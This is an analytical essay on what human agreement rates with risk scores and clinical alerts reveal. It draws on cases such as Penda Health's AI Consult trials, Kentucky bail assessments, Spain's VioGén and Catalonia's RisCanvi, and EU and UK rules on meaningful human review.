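Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders from the month of their launch, and found that acceptance did not steadily decline. However, they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Clinicians may tire more quickly of requests that help researchers than of reminders that help their own patients, though neither study tested this.

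The same clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts. A rate that low can hardly fall further, so a flat rate is not evidence that fatigue has stopped growing. Nurse practitioners accepted 0.9% of these alerts and physicians 0.2%, while the two groups accepted reminders about equally often. Hiring more nurse practitioners would raise the acceptance rate for drug alerts but probably not for reminders.

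Low acceptance doesn't necessarily mean fatigue either. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some staff said useless alerts tired them less because they had never relied on those alerts. Staff also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's chart to do something else. Showing such an alert at a better time might raise the acceptance rate without changing anyone's opinion of its advice.

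### Kentucky judges return to old habits

An early rise in agreement may not last. In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. A 2018 study by law professor Megan Stevenson, reported by The Intercept (2020), found that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the change, with a larger effect for those the tool rated low or moderate risk. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said judges "were going back to their prior ways."

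An evaluator who looked only at the first few months would have found an effect more than twice as large as the one that remained in 2016. But the release rate doesn't measure how often judges agree with high-risk flags. When judges release more people, they agree with more of the low-risk ratings, and they agree with fewer of the high-risk flags if they also release more of the flagged defendants.

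It is also hard to tell why the effect faded. Judges may have lost confidence in the tool, or the pressure to comply with a new law may have worn off. Because the requirement applied statewide, there was no group of Kentucky judges without the tool to show how release rates would have changed anyway.

### Penda Health's hidden comparison group

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, did have such a group when it introduced AI Consult, an assistant that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during a visit. The assistant shows green if it finds no problem, yellow if it has advice that the clinician may choose to read, and red if it finds a serious concern. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can leave the decision unchanged.

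*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the introduction of AI Consult at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave half the clinicians at each clinic access to the tool. For the others, the software ran the same checks and stored the results without showing them.

Penda tracked two figures. A visit "started red" if the first check of any part of it, such as the diagnosis or treatment, was red. It was "left in red" if the last check of any part was red.

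| | Clinicians who saw the warnings | Clinicians whose warnings stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Started red, early in the study** | 45% | 45–50% |
| **Started red, late in the study** | 35% | 45–50% |
| **Left in red, early in the study** | 35–40% | 35–40% |
| **Left in red, late in the study** | 20% | 40% |

At first, seeing the warnings made little difference to how many visits ended in red. A change in patients is unlikely to explain the later fall to 20%, because the rate stayed at about 40% in the group whose warnings were hidden.

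However, after the first month, Penda also began a campaign to get clinicians who had the tool to act on its warnings. Colleagues coached these clinicians, and managers told each one their left-in-red rate and how it ranked against their peers'. Engineers had also made the tool faster. The 20-point gap therefore measures the combined effect of the warnings and the campaign.

Clinicians also differed in ways the average did not show. At the 10th percentile, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, the share rose again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that some of these clinicians had disengaged from the tool.

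The fall in visits that started red suggests that clinicians were learning to anticipate the warnings, which can lower an agreement rate. In an invented example, clinicians trigger 45 warnings in 100 visits and correct the problem in 25 cases, or 56%. After learning to avoid 10 of the problems they used to correct, they trigger 35 warnings and correct the problem in 15 cases, or 43%. The rate has fallen by 13 points, although the same 20 problems remain uncorrected and clinicians need fewer reminders.

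Clinicians may have learned partly how to write notes. A missing vital sign could trigger a red warning, and the coaches encouraged clinicians to complete their notes during the visit instead of afterwards. But care probably improved too. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in visits by clinicians who had it during the campaign. However, these physicians also worked from the notes, and two physicians rating the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

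Care was generally worse when a larger share of visits ended in red. The reviewers found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last treatment check was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. But the error rate for the choice of tests was about 30% whatever the colour, so a fall in red warnings about tests would be weak evidence that clinicians were ordering the right ones.

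### The follow-up trial

A separate trial of the tool's effect on patients began four days after the first study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics and introduced no extra incentives to follow the tool's advice (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026). Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the other patients, and the difference was not significant after adjustment.

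A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The panel also judged whether each clinician's decision to follow or reject the advice was justified.

| Clinician's response | Alerts | Response justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

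The trial's agreement rate is 19.5% if only full adherence counts and 76.8% if partial adherence counts too, so the trial cannot show whether response faded after the campaign ended. The first study counted visits in which a warning remained, while the trial measured how fully clinicians followed individual alerts. Comparing 19.5% with the first study's 80% of visits not left in red would suggest a collapse that may never have happened.

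Clinicians' opinions of a tool are also a poor guide to the trend in agreement. Vyonne Njeri, a Penda clinician, told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026). She still likes having it and credits it with prompting her to check a baby's heart, which led to the diagnosis of a heart defect. As she learned what the tool would say, she could follow less of its advice and still think as highly of it.

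### Habit and skill

Agreement can rise because experts have become used to accepting flags without thinking. If so, they should accept more wrong flags and probably answer faster. Faster answers alone don't establish this, since a doctor who has seen 500 flags may have become quicker at judging them. If her skill is growing, she should accept more correct flags and fewer wrong ones, and these two changes can cancel out in the agreement rate.

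Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could also erode clinicians' skills. An agreement rate would be a poor way to detect this. In the earlier example, doctors agreed with 80% of flags and would have judged 68% of those patients high risk unaided. If the unaided rate later fell to 58% while agreement stayed at 80%, the tool's measured influence would grow from 12 to 22 percentage points. The tool might look more useful because the doctors had become worse at recognising these patients without it.

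Only decisions made without the flag can show this. A hospital could hide the flags for a random sample of patients, or ask doctors to assess old cases without them. It would need to compare patients with similar scores, because the unaided rate would also fall if the flagged patients became less obviously ill.

### When response depends on past flags

A judge who sees a risk score once a month may treat it differently from one who sees it in every case. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, model this by letting a judge's response depend on what the tool has shown in earlier cases. When the tool's recommendation differs from the judge's own view, the judge follows it with a certain probability. In the simplest version,

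probability of following = b + a × share of past cases in which the judge saw the tool

Here b is the judge's starting willingness to follow the tool, and a is how much exposure adds to it. In a second version, the judge can act on only a limited number of high-risk flags, so the probability falls as the judge sees more of them. In a third, the probability falls as the judge sees more of the tool's errors.

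A trial that shows a judge the tool's output in only some cases, as the Dane County trial did in about half, may understate how much agreement would rise if the judge saw it in every case. Suppose a judge would reject 40% of high-risk flags unaided. Suppose also that the share of disagreements in which the judge follows the tool is 0.2 plus 0.4 times the share of cases in which the tool is shown. With the tool in half of cases, the judge follows it in 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 40% of disagreements, which raises agreement with high-risk flags by 0.4 × 40% = 16 percentage points. With the tool in every case, the judge follows it in 60% of disagreements, and agreement rises by 24 points.

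For the capacity version, suppose the judge initially follows the tool in 60% of disagreements, and the tool flags half of all cases as high risk. If seeing flags lowers the probability at the same rate of 0.4, the results move in the opposite direction.

| How the judge responds | Effect when half of cases have the tool | Effect when all cases have it |
|---|---|---|
| More exposure increases response | 16 points | 24 points |
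| More high-risk flags reduce response | 20 points | 16 points |

A trial that randomises cases could therefore underestimate or overestimate the effect of using the tool everywhere. Here the judge's response to the tool changes, while their unaided decisions stay the same. This differs from the problem of a judge learning from the tool and applying the lesson to cases without it.

In the error version, wider use also reduces response, because a judge who sees the tool in more cases sees more mistakes. This result depends on Raji and Liu's debatable assumption that judges count errors as a share of all past cases. A judge might instead care about the share of the tool's predictions that were wrong, which wider use would not change. The error version also requires the judge to find out about errors, which is impossible for flagged defendants who stay in jail.

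Imai and colleagues tested for such carry-over in the Dane County data and found no significant sign of it. Raji and Liu reply that the test looked for effects of case order. After enough cases, the judge's average exposure settles at about half regardless of the order, so the test would probably miss an effect of average exposure.

Their own evidence comes from a simulation, in which they applied the model to the Dane County records and varied how often each simulated judge saw the tool. The estimated effect changed by up to tenfold for non-white women and very little for white men. This shows how much the design of a trial could matter if judges behaved like the model, but it doesn't show that real judges behave that way. To find out, a court could randomly assign some judges to see the tool in a quarter of their cases, others in three-quarters and others in all of them.

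An average over past cases moves a lot during a judge's first few dozen cases and hardly at all after a thousand. If exposure alone drove the judge's response, agreement would therefore drift early and then level off. When a rate starts to move after years of steady use, a new threshold, a new rule or a change in the cases is a more likely cause than exposure.

### Telling the causes apart

Several causes can operate at once, so an evaluator should first check whether the cases, staff or settings have changed, because this requires only ordinary records. Most of the other checks require outcomes or a sample of hidden flags.

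| Possible cause | Effect on agreement | What would distinguish it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients are sicker | Rise | Agreement within each score band stays the same |
| The threshold is higher | Rise | Applying the new threshold to old flags produces the same rise |
| Different experts are deciding | Either | Each expert's own rate stays the same |
| The same score brings a new recommendation | Either | Agreement jumps on the date of the change, at unchanged scores |
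| False alarms have reduced response | Fall | Experts who saw more wrong flags now accept fewer right ones |
| There are too many alerts | Fall | Agreement recovers when the hospital removes repeats |
| Experts have tired of one alert | Fall | Agreement declines from that alert's launch, while newer alerts do better |
| Pressure to follow the tool has faded | Fall | Influence shrinks, and renewed encouragement restores it |
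| Accepting has become a habit | Rise | Experts accept more wrong flags and answer faster |
| Experts judge flags better | Either | They accept more right flags and fewer wrong ones |
| Experts have lost skill | Little change, or a rise | They recognise fewer high-risk patients when the flag is hidden |
| Experts anticipate the flag | Often a fall | They trigger fewer flags than colleagues who never see them |

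## Using agreement rates in targets, audits and legal tests

When staff agree with a tool year after year, its promoters and its auditors can draw opposite conclusions. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* listed higher acceptance among the signs that trust had led to appropriate decisions. Eticas, a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, was more critical of a risk score that police left unchanged in 95% of cases. In *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, it concludes that the decision is "being left to an algorithm".

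### Spanish police and VioGén

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to protect women who report violence by a current or former partner. A police officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and a formula weights the answers to rate the risk of further violence. The rating determines how much protection the woman gets. According to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*, police check on women with the lowest ratings from time to time and give those with the highest an alarm button.

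The 95% figure comes from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona, which Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) cites. Eticas could not produce a newer figure because it had no access to the system's data. Martínez Cristóbal's *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano* (2026) still uses the 2014 figure, citing Eticas. The ministry revised the questionnaire in 2019, and its security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), issued a new protocol. *Estadísticas del Sistema VioGén* (2026) lists four risk levels, down from five. After these changes, the current rate could be quite different, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that the government has refused an outside audit.

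The 95% is also not a flag agreement rate because, as Eticas reports, officers can raise a rating but not lower it. They therefore cannot reject a high-risk flag, and the flag agreement rate is 100% whatever they think. The 95% shows how rarely officers raised a rating, which is closer to a measure of how people respond when the system does not flag a case. In 2021, 87% of active cases were at the two lowest levels and fewer than 1% at the two highest.

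An officer's opinion can affect the rating before the officer decides whether to override it. In *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España* (Martínez Garay, 2025), two officers said in interviews that nearly every item on the questionnaire requires judgement, such as whether a man is excessively jealous. An officer who believes a woman is in danger can answer the doubtful items accordingly, get a high rating and leave it unchanged. The log would then record agreement with a result that the officer had largely chosen.

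### Catalan prisons and RisCanvi

Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate several risks, including the risk that a prisoner will commit a violent crime after release. Staff interview prisoners every six months and enter their findings into the software, which returns a low, medium or high rating. About 100 validators then decide whether the rating fits the information. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, Jordi Camps, an official in the Catalan justice department, says the validators' result matches the algorithm's "in 95% of cases, if not more".

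The article gives no count, period or breakdown by risk level to support this estimate. The breakdown matters because a high overall match rate can hide frequent disagreement about high-risk prisoners. If 90% of ratings were low and validators accepted all of them, they could reject half of the medium and high ratings and still match the algorithm 95% of the time. The figure also excludes later decisions on leave and parole, where prisoners with a high rating can still be released.

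People also disagree about the quality of the ratings. According to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*, the justice department says an external audit it commissioned found "a robust predictive capacity". Martínez Cristóbal emphasises that, in the same audit, the full assessment missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. Euronews (2024) reports that the auditors called the calculations "opaque" and found frontline staff confused about how the system determines risk. Confused staff can still compare a rating with what they know of the prisoner, but their agreement is weak evidence of whether the formula is sound.

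### Earned trust or rubber-stamping

Careful staff will rarely change the ratings of an accurate tool. Martínez Garay describes a test of VioGén on 407 cases, in which 211 women received the lowest rating and only 3 of them reported new violence within three months. Judged by those reports, an officer who left all 211 ratings unchanged would have been right in 98.6% of these cases. We should expect high agreement here even from officers who study every file.

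If officers had raised 11 of the 211 ratings, they would have left 95% unchanged. Those 11 could have included the ratings for all three women who reported new violence, or for none of them. Officers who chose at random would usually have missed all three. A 95% agreement rate is therefore consistent with both excellent judgement and random choice.

Some evidence suggests that professionals can use these tools well. In *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) asked people to predict whether former prisoners would return to prison, then let them revise their answers after seeing the prediction of a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. Participants included professionals who use RisCanvi at work. Accuracy improved slightly with the algorithm's help, and the professionals said they valued it for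 checking difficult cases. However, no prisoner's release depended on their answers, and one of RisCanvi's creators took part in the research.

The argument that officers rubber-stamp VioGén's ratings rests on their working conditions. Eticas cites an observation that officers relied more on the ratings when the pandemic increased their workload. Martínez Cristóbal adds that officers must write an extra report to disagree, and that anyone who departs from an official score will get the blame if things go wrong, whereas a software error is treated as a fault in the protocol.

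The blame argument fits RisCanvi better than VioGén. Someone who supports leave for a prisoner with a high rating takes a personal risk. But police can only raise VioGén's ratings, and an officer has less to fear from raising one needlessly than from leaving a low rating in place before a woman is attacked. If fear of blame were driving their decisions, officers should raise ratings often. Workload, the extra report, a shortage of officers to provide protection, and honest agreement are more plausible reasons for the 95% rate.

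Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, writes that it is about as accurate as human experts but tends to be more lenient. If so, experts working without the algorithm should often rate risk higher than it does. A 95% match would then suggest that the algorithm influences the validators, or that they check only whether the data entry is consistent with the rating.

Evidence of the following kinds would help decide between the two explanations.

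| Evidence | If staff have good reason to agree | If staff approve ratings automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues judge the same cases without seeing the rating | They usually reach the same level | They often reach a different one |
| Some ratings turn out to rest on mistakes | Staff had corrected many of them | Staff had accepted them as often as the others |
| The workload rises | Agreement changes little | Agreement rises |
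| Disagreeing no longer requires a report | Agreement changes little | Agreement falls |

Both explanations can be true at once. Officers who learn that the lowest rating is nearly always right may sensibly stop looking for exceptions. Their decisions would then be about as good as the tool's, but their review would add nothing.

Disagreement doesn't prove careful thought either, so an auditor who counts overrides can mistake a careless one for independent judgement. In 2020, Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry for failing to adequately protect a woman who had reported her husband. According to del Pozo Pérez (2023), the algorithm rated her risk as low, and officers recorded an even lower level without making further inquiries. The rule that Eticas describes would forbid lowering the level, so either the rule came later or the officers did not follow it.

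### Homeland Security's human reviewers

An agency may also point to human review to avoid stricter rules. In April 2025, the White House budget office told US agencies to apply extra safeguards, such as impact assessments and a chance to appeal, to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, reports that the Department of Homeland Security has kept several tools out of this class by arguing that it does not fully rely on their output.

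One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border and alerts agents when it detects what is probably a person. The department argues that the AI "merely alerts to the presence of an item" that it has learned to recognise. Froude, a critic of the department, replies that because agents cannot watch the whole border themselves, the alerts determine where agents go.

Her article gives no figure for how often agents act on an alert, and such a figure would not settle the argument. Suppose agents look at the images and dismiss half the alerts as ranchers or hikers. The 50% override rate would seem to show independent judgement, yet every patrol they sent could still have begun with an alert. A better test would be to count how many patrols began with an alert and how many people agents found where the tower had raised no alert.

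Froude goes too far in claiming that seeing an output necessarily affects what a person does next. In the Dane County bail trial, most of the judge's decisions that agreed with the risk tool would have been the same without it. But that finding came from an experiment, and the department would need similar evidence about its own tools to support its argument. Having a human reviewer does not provide that evidence.

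### SCHUFA and decisions that draw strongly on a score

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect people. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to lend. Otherwise, companies could avoid the restriction by dividing the work.

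The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. This is a flag agreement rate, though the court did not use that term. It is the right rate here because banks may also refuse people with good scores for other reasons. Those refusals would lower overall agreement without making a low score less decisive.

Still, a high agreement rate would not prove that a particular bank drew strongly on the score. A bank that refused 97% of low-scoring applicants might be able to show that it would have refused nearly all of them anyway because of their income. To answer that defence, an applicant would need evidence of how the bank decides without the score, which only the bank is likely to have.

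The GDPR does not cover police work or the enforcement of criminal sentences, which fall under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction. The ruling therefore does not directly decide whether VioGén or RisCanvi makes automated decisions, but its reasoning could matter to both. AlgorithmWatch's article on RisCanvi, which predates the ruling, explains that prisoners would struggle to challenge a rating because judges regard the prison administration as the decision-maker, which is much the same argument SCHUFA made in its defence.

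### Meaningful involvement in the UK

UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, says in its guidance on AI that reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must consider other relevant information instead of applying the output routinely. It also tells organisations to monitor how often and why reviewers accept or reject the output. If reviewers routinely agree and cannot show that they genuinely assessed the cases, their decisions may count as solely automated.

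This is a sensible use of an agreement rate, because routine agreement leads to a demand for proof but does not settle the matter. The tool's accuracy is also no defence. Officers who stopped reading files because the lowest rating was almost always right would have trouble showing that they had assessed anything. The weakness is that reviewers who agree 80% of the time may attract no attention, even if they reject the other 20% at random.

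### Article 14 and the power to override

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to defer to a machine), and disregard or override the output (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

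An agreement rate records what people did, not the abilities that Article 14 concerns. A few overrides show that someone was able to disagree. Having none may mean that disagreement is impossible, or that nobody saw a reason for it. VioGén's rules would be more informative than its 95% agreement rate, because they let officers raise a rating but not lower one that is too high. That may be a reasonable choice for police protection, but it gives officers only part of the power that Article 14 describes.

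The European Commission's draft guidelines are stricter about human review than Homeland Security is. Bauer reports that, under the draft, a high-risk system remains high-risk despite human review if the reviewer cannot actually overturn its output. Written rules that let staff overturn outputs might not meet this test if staff are punished for using them.

Organisations have longer to prepare than they expected. The Act's duties for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include law enforcement and the administration of justice, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to Bauer, an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI in products covered by EU safety law now apply from 2 August 2028.

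It is less certain that the Act covers the Spanish tools. Martínez Garay argues that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi counts as AI because they do not learn after deployment, while Castillo Ocaranza says that RisCanvi is high-risk under the Act. The Act's definition covers systems that "may" adapt after deployment, so the lack of learning probably does not exclude the tools by itself, but their simple statistical methods might.

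How closely someone should review a decision also depends on its purpose. The Interior Ministry's book on VioGén, *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, explains that police can tolerate many false alarms because most protective measures focus on the woman and barely restrict the accused man. It advises judges to treat the same ratings with caution. Police who accept every high rating may only waste some patrols, but a court that did so could jail people who posed no danger.

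### When agreement becomes a target

An agreement rate stops being evidence of what staff think once managers reward or punish them for it. One example is naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that manages care after patients leave hospital. Its algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. In November 2023, the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, and later within 1%, and that employees who didn't risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the tool was a guide and did not determine coverage.

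For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, staff could meet it only by ending the stay on the predicted day. If it applied to an employee's average, the employee would need a 15-day stay to offset a 25-day one, and would have a reason to send one patient home early because another had recovered slowly.

A target like this also makes the algorithm look accurate. If payment stops on the predicted day, most patients will leave around then, and the records will closely match the prediction. The company could then cite this match as a reason to trust the tool, even though its own managers produced it.

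Appeals reveal some mistakes, but only in the cases of patients who appeal. A lawsuit filed in 2023 alleges that patients won more than 90% of appeals against these denials, and that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. The high success rate is troubling, but people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so it does not mean that 90% of all denials were wrong.

Setting a minimum number of overrides would cause a different problem, because reviewers who cannot tell which flags are wrong would reject some correct ones. Suppose reviewers accept 95 of every 100 flags, and an auditor who suspects rubber-stamping asks them to reject at least 15. If they choose the ten extra flags at random and the PPV is 30%, about three of them would be correct. The reviewers would look more independent, but about three more people would be left in danger.

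Some targets may help, as Penda Health's ranking of clinicians by unresolved warnings seems to have done. But Penda also had independent physicians review the care. Without those reviews, nobody could have known whether clinicians were treating patients better or only complying with more warnings.

### Better evidence for an audit

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. An auditor who cannot measure harm directly can at least check whether reviewers catch errors. The most useful method is to have other experts review a sample of cases in which the flag was accepted, without showing them the flag or the first decision. The sample should also include cases with rejected flags and cases with no flag, or the new reviewers will know that every case was flagged and accepted.

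Suppose staff accepted 100 sampled flags, but a second expert, working blind, rates only 45 of those cases as high risk. The tool may have swayed the staff, or experts may simply disagree a lot about such cases. A third expert, also working blind, can help show which explanation is more likely. If the two blind reviewers agree on 90 of the 100 cases, disagreement between experts is unlikely to explain why staff accepted the 55 flags that the second expert did not rate as high risk.

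Auditors can also give staff fictional files with deliberately wrong scores. If staff correct none of 60 such scores, the true share they would correct is probably below about 5%. If they correct 45, it is probably between 64% and 86%. The test should also include files with correct scores, because someone who rejects every score would catch every error. Staff who know they are taking a test may read more carefully than usual, so a poor result is more informative than a good one.

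A short time per case can show that no proper review took place. If a file takes ten minutes to read and the typical approval takes 40 seconds, reviewers are not reading the files. A long time does not prove that a proper review took place, because someone may only have left the screen open.

When no one has recorded how long assessments take, staffing figures give a rough check on whether staff had enough time. Euronews reports that RisCanvi affected about 7,713 people as of 2022. If each person had two assessments a year, each with one validator, 100 validators would handle about three a week each. Unless other duties take up their time, overload doesn't obviously explain their 95% agreement rate. Spain's police had less time for each assessment. Martínez Garay reports that 2,839 officers were protecting women in about 73,000 active cases in July 2022, or 26 cases per officer, and women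 at medium risk needed a new assessment every 30 days.

To find out whether staff have authority to disagree, an auditor should first check whether the rules let them both raise and lower a rating, and whether either change needs a supervisor's approval. The auditor should then examine what happened after overrides, including how often supervisors reversed them and whether the staff involved suffered for it. Comparing how people were treated after following a wrong score and after wrongly rejecting a correct one would test Martínez Cristóbal's claim about blame. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without the power to do it.

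When organisations ask reviewers to explain in writing why they agreed or disagreed with a flag, the reasons should include facts about the case, preferably ones the model did not use. An auditor can test this by removing the names, shuffling the reasons and asking a colleague to match them to the files. A reason that could apply to any of the files, such as "consistent with the risk score", does not show that the reviewer read the file.
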